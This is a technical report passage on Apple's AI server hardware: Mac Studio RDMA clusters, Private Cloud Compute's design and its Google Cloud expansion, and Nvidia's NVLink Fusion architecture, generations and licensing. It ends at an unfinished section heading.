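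Before EXO released its RDMA version, Apple lent four M3 Ultra Mac Studios to Jeff Geerling, an independent hardware reviewer. The four machines had 1.5 TB of memory in total and cost just under $40,000. Geerling (2025) reported in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that RDMA lowered latency from 300 microseconds to less than 50. He ran several very large models with EXO and with llama.cpp, another popular program for running models locally. AppleInsider published more of the exact speeds from his charts.

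The table shows how many tokens per second different clusters generated with RDMA. A dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Test | Model | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geerling, M3 Ultra, EXO | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | – | – | 32 |
| Geerling, M3 Ultra, EXO | DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Geerling, M3 Ultra, EXO | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |
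| Apple, M5 Ultra, MLX | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | Too large | – | Over 36 |

Four Macs ran DeepSeek V3.1 only about 1.5 times as fast as one. Apple ran Qwen 3.6, a much smaller model with 27 billion parameters, nearly three times as fast on four M3 Ultras as on one. Apple claims that four M5 Ultra Mac Studios are up to three times as fast as one, but it doesn't name the model in its announcement.

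The type of model probably explains much of the difference. Qwen 3.6 uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, so dividing the work of reading them among four chips saves a lot of time. With a mixture-of-experts model, each chip has little to read between exchanges, so delays take up a larger share of the total time.

Apple's test of Muse Spark Open shows how much speed a cluster can lose. The model has 42 billion active parameters, so the chips must read about 25 GB per token at the compression Apple used. The memory bandwidth of four M5 Ultras would allow nearly 190 tokens per second, but Apple measured just over 36. That is less than the 47 that a single M5 Ultra's bandwidth would allow if it had enough memory to hold the model. Arithmetic, reading the KV cache and software overhead contribute to the gap, as does waiting for the link, so NVLink alone would not close all of it.

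Few tests isolate the effect of RDMA. In Geerling's tests, two Macs ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 21.6 tokens per second with EXO and 18.5 with llama.cpp, which did not support RDMA. With Qwen3 235B, EXO became faster as Geerling added Macs, while llama.cpp became slower. But llama.cpp also divides the model differently, giving each Mac a group of whole layers, so the two programs send different traffic between Macs.

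*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, by the technology research firm Creative Strategies, reports a much larger effect for Kimi K2: 25 tokens per second with RDMA, compared with 5 over a standard Thunderbolt connection. The wording doesn't make clear whether the firm measured or estimated the lower figure. That drop is plausible for tensor parallelism, since the calculation above also gives about 5 tokens per second for a ring with ordinary network delays. The firm's claim that RDMA cuts latency by 99 per cent looks too high, because Huang and colleagues found a reduction of about 90 per cent compared with Ethernet.

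### Bandwidth in practice

Thunderbolt 5 may deliver much less than the 10 GB/s in the worked example. Huang and colleagues got only about 20 gigabits per second (2.5 GB/s) from each RDMA link between their M3 Ultras, and about 100 gigabits per second in total when they joined two Macs through all six ports. Other testers report higher speeds for a single cable. Geerling puts real-world Thunderbolt throughput at 50 to 60 gigabits per second, and the developer miroovh, in *mlx-jaccl-cluster*, reports a peak of 8.05 GB/s (64 gigabits per second) between Macs with the smaller M4 Pro chip. The testers used different chips and software, which might explain the difference.

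All-reduces were even slower. Using four Macs and one version of JACCL, Huang and colleagues measured a 64-megabyte all-reduce at 5.6 gigabits per second, practically the same as the 5.5 over Ethernet. At that rate, the exchanges for the 8,192-token prompt would take about 31 seconds instead of 3.2. RDMA greatly reduced the delay for small messages but did not make large exchanges noticeably faster.

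Software was part of the cause, because that version of JACCL sent every Mac's full result to all the others, used one cable per pair and relied on a single CPU thread. The researchers changed it to use two cables per pair and several threads, which doubled the speed to 11.6 gigabits per second. The ring option that Apple described in June should also help with large messages, although no comparable measurement is available. Extra cables don't speed up the 8-to-16-kilobyte messages of ordinary token generation, because splitting such a small message takes longer than sending it whole.

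The same researchers also trained a model on their cluster, which suited Thunderbolt better. Each Mac held a full copy of a 9-billion-parameter model and processed different training examples. The Macs had to combine only their proposed changes to the parameters, and they could do much of that while the GPUs were still calculating. Four Macs processed 936 tokens per second, 3.5 times as many as one.

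### How large a cluster can be

Thunderbolt 5 has no equivalent of a network switch, so Macs in a cluster connect directly to one another. If every pair has its own cable, each of N Macs needs N − 1 ports, and the cluster needs N(N − 1)/2 cables, or six for four Macs. A Mac mini with three Thunderbolt 5 ports can't join a fully connected cluster of more than four. An Ultra Mac Studio has six ports, enough in principle to connect seven machines with 21 cables, but the published tests and Apple's demonstrations have used at most four.

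A ring has no such limit because each Mac needs only two ports. Apple shows how to connect five Macs this way. But RDMA over Thunderbolt cannot route data, so software on the Macs in between has to relay messages. With eight Macs, a ring all-reduce takes 14 rounds. At 21.3 microseconds per round, the 160 exchanges in the example would take 48 milliseconds for each token, longer than one M5 Ultra would need to read the entire model.

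Reliability is also an obstacle to using such a cluster as a server. Geerling worked with prerelease software and had to restart his machines repeatedly. *Project Report Bio AI Synergy FDI 2025* (2026), from a Romanian university that connected four Mac Studios with EXO, found that pipeline parallelism over RDMA was the most stable arrangement and that tensor parallelism still had intermittent faults. miroovh could not get EXO to work with RDMA on M4 Pro Mac minis and wrote a simpler program instead.

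Geerling doubted that the Thunderbolt plugs would stay in place for long in many settings. He suggested that Apple replace some of the ports with QSFP, the sturdier network connector on the DGX Spark, so that owners could use switches and build clusters of more than four Macs. He also had to use the graphical interface on each machine to upgrade macOS.

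## The servers Apple already uses for its own AI

Apple has run AI models on servers of its own design since 2024, when it introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC). PCC is the best evidence of what Apple's chips can already do in a data centre and of why Apple might want Nvidia's help. Apple has described PCC's privacy protections in detail but published much less about its performance.

### How PCC handles a request

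In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to find out how a request travels. To use Private Cloud Compute, a device needs digital passes that Apple calls tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model writes.

1. Software on the device chooses between the local model and PCC. Proofreading stays on the device, for example, while summarising a text or an email goes to PCC. The user does not see which one the software has chosen and cannot restrict it to the local model.
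2. If the device has no valid passes, it first gets a reusable one from Apple's identity service. Apple approves this pass with a blind signature, which lets it sign the pass without seeing it, so it cannot later match the pass to the user. The device then exchanges proof of the reusable pass for a batch of one-time passes.
3. The device checks an attestation, which is a signed record of the software that a PCC server is running. It encrypts the request together with the reusable pass and attaches a one-time pass outside the encryption.
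4. A relay run by another company forwards the package. The relay can see the user's internet address but not the request. Apple's gateway receives the package without the address, checks the one-time pass and sends the package on to a server, which Apple calls a node.
5. The node decrypts the request, checks the reusable pass, runs the model and returns the answer. It must then delete the user's data.

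The node has to decrypt the request because running a large model on encrypted data isn't practical. *PCC* (2024), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that homomorphic encryption can calculate with data that stays encrypted, but is too slow for this purpose. The privacy of a request therefore depends on the node's hardware and software.

Apple sets five requirements for these servers. A node must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, which Apple calls stateless computation. The system must enforce its guarantees by technical means rather than by company policy alone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out privileged access that would let staff bypass the protections, even to repair a serious fault. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's data without compromising the system broadly. Finally, outside researchers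 must be able to verify these guarantees.

Several of these requirements depend on the chip. Like an iPhone, a PCC node has a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects encryption keys, and Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start. Apple also left out tools that most server operators consider essential. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple says the nodes have no interactive debugging tools and no remote shell, which administrators usually use to log in and type commands.

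Outside checks have found some differences between Apple's documents and the working system. Dittmar and colleagues could use a one-time pass two to five times. They also found that the servers did not check the signature on the reusable pass, although Apple's published code includes that check. These faults weaken Apple's control over who can use PCC, but they do not expose anyone's requests. A third finding affects privacy because each one-time pass has an extra value that can link it to the device's reusable pass. Someone with all three could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits the risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request.

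The researchers could not check everything because Apple publishes only part of the source code for the software its nodes run. Apple also publishes the compiled software, but outsiders cannot rebuild it from source to confirm that the two match.

### What Apple has published about the links between nodes

According to Tom's Hardware, most PCC servers already use the in-house links that The Information's sources consider too slow and costly. If so, Apple's interest in NVLink comes from experience with working servers as well as from the limits of Thunderbolt clusters of Macs.

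Apple's documents confirm that PCC nodes work together. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published policies, reproduces the contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide. One topic is "transitive trust", in which a node validates other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, so the device can trust a group of nodes without checking each one itself.

Another topic is PCC Agent, software that carries out a task in several steps and coordinates tools on different nodes. This doesn't require splitting a model across nodes. One node might decode a video while another runs a language model, and they would exchange data only between steps. An ordinary network could easily handle that traffic, unlike the constant exchanges of tensor parallelism.

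The published source code contains a stronger hint that Apple combines nodes to run one model. 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* lists a component called AppleComputeEnsembler. The name suggests software that groups nodes, although 9to5Mac took it to refer to the general management of computing resources.

None of this shows how fast the links are. The guide's table of contents lists no topic on the physical connection or its bandwidth, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* highlights code for attestation, log filtering and researchers' tools. Apple chose this material so that outsiders could check its privacy promises, and the security of a link doesn't depend on its speed.

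A more specific account has much weaker support, and Apple has not confirmed it. gentic.news' *Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an AI-generated article, relays speculation by the leaker @mweinbach that each node contains four M2 Ultra chips. Every chip would connect to the other three through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for expansion cards inside a computer, and the node would draw about 1.5 kilowatts. If he is right, Apple already builds a machine with as many Ultra chips as the larger version of the M8 Ultra server, and the chips are directly connected, which helps keep delays short.

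Even a complete description of the link would not be enough to check The Information's claim that it is too costly and too slow. A security guide would not include Apple's manufacturing costs, the number of servers it expects to build or the price of the alternatives, all of which determine whether the link is too costly. Whether it is too slow depends on the size of the model and the number of users.

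PCC's privacy rules may also make a fast link harder to build. When nodes share a model, the data passing between them comes from a user's request, so Apple has to protect it. If encryption added 5 microseconds to each exchange, the 160 exchanges in the earlier example of an 80-layer model would add 0.8 milliseconds per token, about 11% of the 7.3 milliseconds four M5 Ultras need to read that model.

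### The M2 Ultra servers and their limits

The first PCC servers used the M2 Ultra, which Apple introduced in Macs in June 2023. In 2024 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Apple was raising M-series production to record volumes, mostly by making more M2 Ultras. Apple was then slow to replace the chip. MacRumors, in *Apple Intelligence Servers Expected to Get All-New, Turbocharged Chip* (2024), expected the servers to get M4 chips during 2025. But Miller writes in *Apple plans M5-based Private Cloud Compute architecture for Apple Intelligence* that neither the M4 nor the M3 Ultra seems to have been widely used in them.

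By July 2026, Apple was reportedly struggling with the performance of its M2 Ultra servers and had approached chip startups about acquiring the companies, according to Tilley and Pau's *Apple Hunts for AI Chip Acquisitions* in The Information. 9to5Mac's *Apple looking into buying chip startups to strengthen its AI infrastructure* adds that Apple still used these servers for some of its AI processing, while the more demanding work of the new Siri ran on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. The Next Web's *Apple is shopping for chip companies* (2026) goes further, saying that Apple tried its own machines for Siri and found them inadequate.

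The chip's specifications make such trouble plausible. In a Mac, the M2 Ultra has at most 192 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 0.8 TB/s. Holding a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would take at least three of these chips. If generating each token required reading 20 GB from memory, one chip's bandwidth would allow at most 40 tokens per second. The reports don't specify whether memory, arithmetic or the link caused the poor performance.

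Wccftech relayed a report that the great majority of Apple's AI servers were unused. If Apple had spare servers and still sent its hardest work to Google, those servers were probably unsuited to that work, and adding more of them would not have helped.

### Houston, the M5 and the M5 Ultra

Apple has nevertheless kept building servers. On 23 October 2025 Tim Cook, then its chief executive, announced that a new factory in Houston had begun shipping them to Apple's data centres. Apple had previously outsourced nearly all of its server manufacturing to other countries, according to *Apple's Houston-built AI servers are now shipping, according to CEO Tim Cook* (Tom's Hardware). Already having the Houston production line would make it easier for Apple to build a server for sale.

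Miller found references to a newer machine in PCC software from early 2026. The machine has the model number J226C and an M5 chip, and it runs a "Private Cloud Compute Agent Worker". The worker's name resembles that of the PCC Agent in Apple's guide, so these machines may mainly coordinate multi-step tasks.

Photographs that a leaker posted in August appear to show such a server. Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5* (2026) describes removable boards, each with a single M5, mounted in groups of eight. Each board has an edge connector that plugs into a backplane, the circuit board that connects the parts of a server. tbreak counts 32 boards in the chassis and reports the leaker's statement that the server needs a Mac Studio to control it. Both outlets warn that the photographs are unverified, although tbreak says they match pictures Apple released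 from the Houston factory.

A server like this would suit many small jobs better than one large model. The M5 in Apple's laptops has at most 32 GB of memory, so 32 of them would have about a terabyte in total. That would be enough for a trillion-parameter model only if the software split it across at least sixteen boards. The photographs do not show what kind of data link runs through the backplane or how fast it is.

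Siegler quotes Bloomberg's July report that Apple would soon deploy a larger server based on the M5 Ultra, code-named J246. If each node used one M5 Ultra with 512 GB of memory, it would have more than two and a half times the memory of an M2 Ultra and 50% more memory bandwidth. Many models that now need several M2 Ultras would fit on one chip, so Apple could run them without its slow links.

### Baltra, a separate chip

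Apple is also reportedly designing a chip called Baltra to address the M2 Ultra's limits. The Information revealed the project in December 2024 and called it Apple's first server chip made specifically for AI. Broadcom, a chip company that helps others design processors, was working on Baltra's networking technology. According to Wccftech, Apple could build Baltra from several chiplets with different functions, and Broadcom might help the finished processors communicate inside Apple's servers.

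Descriptions of the chip differ. MacRumors (2024) cites The Information's report that it contains "many duplicates" of the Neural Engine. MacRumors (2025), summarising a Bloomberg report from May 2025, describes a family of chips with two, four and eight times as many CPU and GPU cores as the M3 Ultra. The first design would be a specialised AI chip, and the second would be more like an enlarged Mac processor. Baltra might include both kinds, or one description might be out of date or wrong.

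Its schedule has slipped. The Information first expected mass production by 2026, and Bloomberg expected Apple to finish the chips by 2027. In July 2026, The Information reported that Baltra would miss its planned 2026 debut. In a note that month, available through Reportify's *The Right Chips For the AI Job?* (2026), stock-market analysts expected Apple's first custom AI server chip in the first half of 2027 and a second generation in 2028.

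No report connects Baltra with the M8 Ultra server. Baltra is a custom chip for Apple's own data centres, whereas the planned server would use a Mac processor and be sold to customers. Rooprai and Sriram's account of the M8 Ultra plan does not mention Baltra.

Some coverage confuses Apple's server projects. The Next Web reports Baltra's delay, then immediately gives Bloomberg's 2029 date for a chip that could rival Nvidia's. A reader could easily conclude that Baltra had been delayed until 2029, but Bloomberg gave that date for the server chip based on the M7 Ultra. The table lists the projects separately.

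| Project | Processor | Reported timing | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PCC servers | M2 Ultra | In use since 2024 | Apple's own services |
| J226C | M5 | In PCC software by early 2026 | Apple's own services |
| J246 | M5 Ultra | "Soon", as of July 2026 | Apple's own services |
| Baltra | Custom AI server chip | Planned for 2026, then delayed | Apple's own services |
| Unnamed server chip | Based on the M7 Ultra | By 2029 | Apple's own services |
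| M8 Ultra server | Two or four M8 Ultras | 2029 at the earliest | Sale to customers |

If Broadcom is already developing a way to connect Apple's server chips, Apple might be expected to use it for the M8 Ultra server too. Apple's interest in NVLink could mean that Broadcom's technology does not suit a Mac processor, that it is late, or simply that a different team at Apple is comparing its options.

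### Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that its newest Apple Foundation Models, the models behind its AI features, draw on technology from Google's Gemini models. They range from small models on the device to large ones in the cloud. The models for the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and using software tools, run on Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud. Nvidia says these GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. Apple's post does not give the names or sizes of the models used for these tasks.

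The move posed a privacy problem because Apple had built PCC around its own chips and operating system. In an ordinary cloud, the operator's software controls the machine and can read the memory of any program on it. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. Google's servers have Intel processors with TDX, which encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares the physical one) and keeps the operator's software out. A GPU has its own memory, which also needs protection. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory. The GPU also produces an attestation, which software can use to check it before sending it user data.

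These features might not stop an attacker who controlled the machine outside the virtual machine from learning something through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Apple therefore extends its checks to all the software on the server, from the firmware to the operator's operating system, and promises to publish all of it in compiled form. It also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in PCC, which makes it harder to add a tampered one undetected. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so breaking one vendor's security would not be enough to fake it.

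A user's device trusts only software that Apple has approved, wherever the server is. But Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest requests may not have had all of them.

Apple has not said that its own servers were inadequate. Its announcement explains that the most demanding tasks would go to Google Cloud, but shortly afterwards states that PCC "continues to power the most demanding Apple Intelligence features". The industry publication Converge Digest (2026) calls the change a pragmatic shift and says that Apple's newer AI work increasingly needs accelerators on a large scale. That explanation fits The Information's reporting and the hardware. A Blackwell B200 GPU has about 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, ten times as much as an M2 Ultra, and NVLink can connect it to many others. Apple probably would not have rebuilt its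 privacy system for another company's machines if its own could have done the work as well.

The decision was still about servers that use the M2 Ultra, a chip from 2023. Siegler sees the planned M5 Ultra and M7 Ultra servers as a way for Apple to end its reliance on Google Cloud. The decision does not show that Apple's links were the problem, since Blackwell also has much faster memory and arithmetic than the M2 Ultra.

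Apple had allowed only its own chips to handle private requests, but it has now found a way to trust Nvidia's with them, which removes one possible obstacle to using NVLink. If Apple also used the M8 Ultra server in PCC, it would have to extend the same kind of checks to any Nvidia parts that carried user data between the chips.

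## What NVLink Fusion is and what Nvidia supplies with it

Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025 for companies that design their own processors but do not want to develop a scale-up link and rack. Its central part is a chiplet that a customer puts in the same package as its accelerator. Nvidia also sells the switches that this chiplet connects to and offers racks, memory technology, networking equipment and software.

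### From one accelerator to another

Suppose one accelerator needs data from another's memory. According to Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, a set of engineering slides from August 2025, the request passes through these parts:

1. **The accelerator die.** The request can come from a processing core or from a DMA (direct memory access) engine, a circuit that copies data while the cores do other work. The chip's designers can give the cores direct access to other chips' memory or restrict that access to the DMA engines.
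2. **The UCIe interface.** Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for joining chiplets. The request crosses it to reach Nvidia's NVLink chiplet, which sits beside the accelerator die.
3. **The NVLink chiplet.** This bridge converts the request into NVLink's own format.
4. **The SerDes.** These circuits (the name is short for serialiser/deserialiser) turn many slow parallel signals into a few very fast ones, because a cable has room for far fewer wires than a chip package.
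5. **The spine.** Copper cables carry the signals from the accelerators to the switches elsewhere in the rack.
6. **The switch.** It forwards the request to the accelerator that holds the data. That accelerator's own chiplet converts the request back, and the data returns by the same route.

UCIe is the only open standard on this route, and Nvidia follows it only for the physical connection. The messages use Nvidia's own format, which resembles CHI, a protocol from the chip designer Arm that Nvidia has adapted for NVLink. In a technical blog post, Nvidia argues that UCIe leaves customers free to choose a different link for later chips. Those customers could keep the physical interface, but they would probably have to change the circuits that produce the messages.

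An accelerator can read and write another accelerator's memory directly over NVLink. It can also perform atomic operations, which read a value, change it and write it back without interruption. RDMA over Thunderbolt allows neither. NVLink therefore works more like shared memory, although an accelerator still reads its own memory much faster than another's.

Nvidia's Blackwell-generation rack has 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips with 72 ports each. Every GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip, so data passes through only one switch chip between any two GPUs. A GPU can spread a large transfer across all 18 links to use its full bandwidth. Each switch chip handles 7.2 TB/s, for a total of about 130 TB/s.

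The switches can also do some of the arithmetic in an all-reduce, using a feature Nvidia calls SHARP. A switch reads the matching partial results from all the accelerators, adds them and sends the total back to each one. If 72 chips passed the data around a ring instead, each would send almost twice the size of the message over 142 rounds. With SHARP, each chip sends its data roughly once and does not have to wait for data to travel around the ring.

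Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* (2026) claims that NVLink connects accelerators with a third of the latency of off-the-shelf Ethernet and can handle ten times as many packets per second. Nvidia gives these figures only as ratios, so they cannot replace the measured delays in the earlier examples.

### NVLink-C2C

NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) is a separate link that connects nearby processors, usually a CPU and an accelerator, without a switch. It is coherent, which means that if one processor changes a value in memory, the other will not keep using an old copy.

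With C2C, a GPU can use the CPU's memory as an extension of its own. Nvidia uses C2C this way in the DGX Spark and its large data-centre systems. In the Vera Rubin system, each of the 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs is paired with two Rubin GPUs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists 65 TB/s of C2C bandwidth for the rack, which comes to 1.8 TB/s for each CPU and its two GPUs.

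Nvidia supplies NVLink as a finished chiplet and C2C as a circuit design that the customer builds into its own CPU die. The customer therefore has to plan for C2C early in the CPU's design.

Nvidia recommends C2C for connecting a customer's own CPU to Nvidia GPUs. The GPUs are then connected to one another through the switches by ordinary NVLink. A company with its own accelerator can connect it to a CPU with either C2C or PCIe. Nvidia says C2C is up to six times as energy-efficient as PCIe.

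### NVLink generations and a 2029 product

In 2016, the first version of NVLink gave each GPU 160 GB/s of bandwidth, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers*. Nvidia introduced the NVLink switch two years later, initially for eight GPUs. The table shows the generations an NVLink Fusion customer might use. A domain is the group of chips that NVLink joins into one scale-up system. Bandwidths are totals for both directions.

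| Generation | Bandwidth per chip | Largest domain |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5 (2024) | 1.8 TB/s | 72 chips |
| NVLink 6 (2026) | 3.6 TB/s, or 3 TB/s in some newer Nvidia material | 72 chips |
| NVLink 7 and later (planned) | 5.4 TB/s for the NVLink 7 chiplet; no figure for NVLink 8 | Up to 1,152 chips |

Nvidia has published two bandwidth figures for NVLink 6. Its product page for NVLink Fusion still gives 3.6 TB/s, while its September 2026 announcement of a new customer, d-Matrix, gives 3 TB/s. The lower figure matches the reduced specification for the Rubin GPU. At 3 TB/s per chip, 72 chips would have a total of 216 TB/s, not the 260 TB/s that Nvidia advertises.

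Nvidia plans NVLink domains that span more than one rack. In March 2026 it announced a system that would connect eight racks of 72 GPUs, or 576 GPUs, through copper and optical links. The Decoder reports that a new rack design, Kyber, would hold 144 GPUs. Eight Kyber racks would hold 1,152 GPUs.

Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs in its system names, which makes its older plans confusing. In the August 2025 slides, "NVL144" refers to a rack with 72 GPU packages, because the number counts the two GPU dies in each package. "NVL576" refers to a single Kyber rack in those slides, but the March 2026 system of that name fills eight racks.

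A product launched in 2029 would probably use NVLink 7 or NVLink 8. Nvidia says it offers NVLink Fusion with each generation of its racks, and it has promised a new NVLink every year. If Nvidia kept to that pace after 2026, NVLink 8 would arrive in 2028. But NVLink 6 came two years after NVLink 5, and at that rate NVLink 7 would arrive in 2028 and NVLink 8 in 2030.

A customer's chip may also come out later than the Nvidia systems that use the same NVLink generation. Amazon designed its Trainium4 accelerator for NVLink 6, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, but Trainium4 is not due until 2027. With a similar delay, a 2029 chip would use whichever generation Nvidia ships in 2028.

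### Connecting chips directly or through a switch

NVLink can connect chips without a switch. In a direct mesh, each chip divides its links among the others. Nvidia has built four-GPU systems this way, and the arrangement resembles four Macs with a cable between every pair.

In a mesh, a chip can use only part of its bandwidth to reach any one neighbour. An NVLink 5 GPU can send 900 GB/s in total, but only 300 GB/s to each of the other three GPUs in a mesh of four, and about 129 GB/s to each of the other seven in a mesh of eight. With a switch, it can send the full 900 GB/s to any one of the others.

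How much a switch helps depends on the traffic. In an all-reduce, every chip can send equal amounts to all the others, which keeps all of a mesh's links busy. A mesh does worse when traffic is uneven, for example when many tokens need experts on the same chip. Two chips lose no bandwidth without a switch, because each can devote every link to the other.

A mesh is simpler and has no switch to buy, power or cool. But it lacks SHARP, and it becomes impractical as the number of chips grows. A fully connected mesh of 72 chips would need 2,556 connections, and each chip would have only 18 links to connect to the other 71.

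### Nvidia's performance comparisons

In its technical post, Nvidia compared four GPUs in a mesh, eight GPUs with a switch, and 72 GPUs with switches, all at the same NVLink speed. It measured throughput per watt at different response speeds, since an operator can usually serve more users by answering each one more slowly. Eight GPUs did significantly better than four, and 72 did best.

Nvidia blames the four-GPU system's poor result on the divided bandwidth of the mesh. But the eight-GPU system had both a switch and twice as many GPUs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the switch. A fairer test for a small server would compare four GPUs in a mesh with four GPUs on a switch.

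In a second comparison, from August 2026, Nvidia ran the DeepSeek-V4-Pro language model on GB300 NVL72, its rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and on B300 systems, which have the same generation of GPU but not the 72-GPU domain. The prompts and answers were each about 1,000 tokens long. At speeds between 70 and 100 tokens per second per user, the rack produced more than ten times as many tokens per GPU as the B300 systems.

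In December 2025, Nvidia claimed a much smaller advantage, saying that 72 connected accelerators delivered up to three times the performance. It based this claim on a comparison of the earlier GB200 NVL72 with a system of eight B200 GPUs. Both systems had NVLink switches, so this comparison is better evidence of the benefit of a larger domain.

Some benefit is plausible, because running a mixture-of-experts model on 72 GPUs instead of eight leaves fewer experts on each GPU. Each time a GPU reads an expert's parameters, it can then use them for more users' tokens. But the size of the gain depends on the model, the software and the response speed. The tenfold figure comes from the middle of the speed range, where the difference was large.

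These are Nvidia's own tests, and all of them used Nvidia GPUs. They do not show how fast another company's accelerator would be with an NVLink chiplet. They are also a poor guide to how a server with two or four chips would perform, since most of the reported advantage comes from connecting dozens of chips.

### Racks, networking and software

Nvidia offers the link as part of a complete rack design called MGX. In the Blackwell version, 18 trays hold the processors and nine hold the switches. The rack also contains power supplies, liquid cooling and the cable spine. Nvidia publishes the design through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, and several manufacturers make the parts.

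Some customers may value the rack as much as the link. Nvidia claims that developing a comparable rack can cost billions of dollars and take years. A data-centre operator could also install MGX racks before deciding whether to fill them with GPUs or its own accelerators, because both use the same power and cooling. Jack Luoh of the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta told Nvidia that his company has almost fully automated assembly of Vera Rubin systems and could reuse most of that investment for other companies' chips.

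To connect racks with one another, Nvidia sells network cards, Ethernet and InfiniBand switches, and BlueField processors, which handle networking and storage tasks so that the CPU doesn't have to. Customers can use other companies' equipment instead. Amazon plans to keep its own Elastic Fabric Adapter network and Nitro cards.

The software includes NCCL, Nvidia's library for all-reduces and similar exchanges, which does much the same job as Apple's JACCL. Developers already use NCCL through the main AI frameworks, and it can find the best routes through a given system. Nvidia also supplies tools that set up the switches, find faults and manage large groups of machines.

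A customer would still have to write much of its own software. Nvidia's slides show a separate layer of NCCL for other companies' accelerators, as well as a driver for the accelerator. NVLink Fusion would not let a custom accelerator run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its GPUs. Nvidia offers its CUDA libraries for systems that combine a custom CPU with Nvidia GPUs, because the GPUs in those systems run the CUDA code.

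### NVHBM

In August 2026 Nvidia added a memory technology, NVHBM, to the programme. Standard HBM stacks have a base die at the bottom, and the circuit that controls the memory is on the accelerator. NVHBM moves this controller into the base die and uses a narrower connection to the accelerator, which frees space on the accelerator for more computing circuits.

Nvidia claims that NVHBM will provide up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, the version after the HBM4 in Rubin. It also claims 15% lower memory power and up to 25% more room on the accelerator die than with HBM4E. The extra bandwidth would allow faster token generation. These figures are forecasts for future products, and no customer has published measurements.

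Nvidia also estimates that the power savings would let a one-gigawatt data centre power 15,000 more accelerators. This is a gain of about 3%, since the site could otherwise power 500,000 at Nvidia's assumed 2,000 watts each.

Memory suppliers will make NVHBM to Nvidia's design. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, is the first company to work on it. Nvidia describes NVHBM as an addition to NVLink Fusion and does not say that customers must use it.

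### Which combinations Nvidia allows

At launch, Nvidia described only two ways to use the programme. A customer could combine its own CPU with Nvidia GPUs, or its own accelerator with an Nvidia CPU. Either way, one of the main processors had to come from Nvidia. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025) reports that Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, called the two configurations "a starting point".

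The Next Platform concluded that this prevented a customer from connecting its own CPUs and its own accelerators through Nvidia's switches, or from directly linking two, four or eight of its own chips.

Nvidia soon dropped the first of these limits. A rack diagram in its August 2025 slides shows either an Nvidia or a custom CPU alongside either an Nvidia GPU or a custom accelerator. The technical post also lists a "combined custom CPU and custom XPU" as an option.

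Amazon says NVLink Fusion will let its Trainium4 chips and Graviton CPUs work together in MGX racks. Such a rack could be built without any Nvidia CPUs or GPUs.

Apple's server would still contain other Nvidia parts. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* notes that Nvidia can sell both the chiplets and the switches for NVLink Fusion racks. Marvell, a chip company that helps others design accelerators, may supply some of the network instead. Marvell (2026) said it would provide "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking", but this does not make clear whether it could replace Nvidia's switches.

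It is less certain whether Nvidia has dropped the limit on direct links. Nvidia said in December 2025 that customers could use "as little or much of the platform as they want", which might include using the chiplet without a switch. But its public descriptions of the programme show custom accelerators connected through switches, and the accelerator makers that have announced plans intend to use full racks. A server with only two or four custom chips, linked directly, would be a new kind of NVLink Fusion system.

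### Licensing

Nvidia has not published a price list or a standard contract for NVLink Fusion. When d-Matrix, an American startup that makes AI inference chips, joined in September 2026, it licensed both the link and Nvidia's rack designs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to ServerNews' *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion* (2026). The price per chip and any minimum switch commitment are therefore not public.

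Nvidia has invested in its partners in some of the known deals. It invested $2 billion in Marvell in March 2026. On 31 August Nvidia (2026) announced that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek would adopt NVLink Fusion and that Nvidia had bought $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds, debt that can become shares.

Network World's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI* describes MediaTek as adopting NVLink Fusion in return for the investment. Nvidia's announcement mentions both the investment and the adoption but doesn't make one a condition of the other. Both partners also help other companies design chips, so their terms may differ greatly from those for a company that only wants to use NVLink in its own product.

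Under an earlier deal, IBM built NVLink into its Power9 processors to connect them to Nvidia GPUs in two American government supercomputers, Summit and Sierra. The Next Platform reports that the companies did not agree on how to work together on the next generation, and IBM left NVLink out of its Power10 chips.

### Who has adopted it

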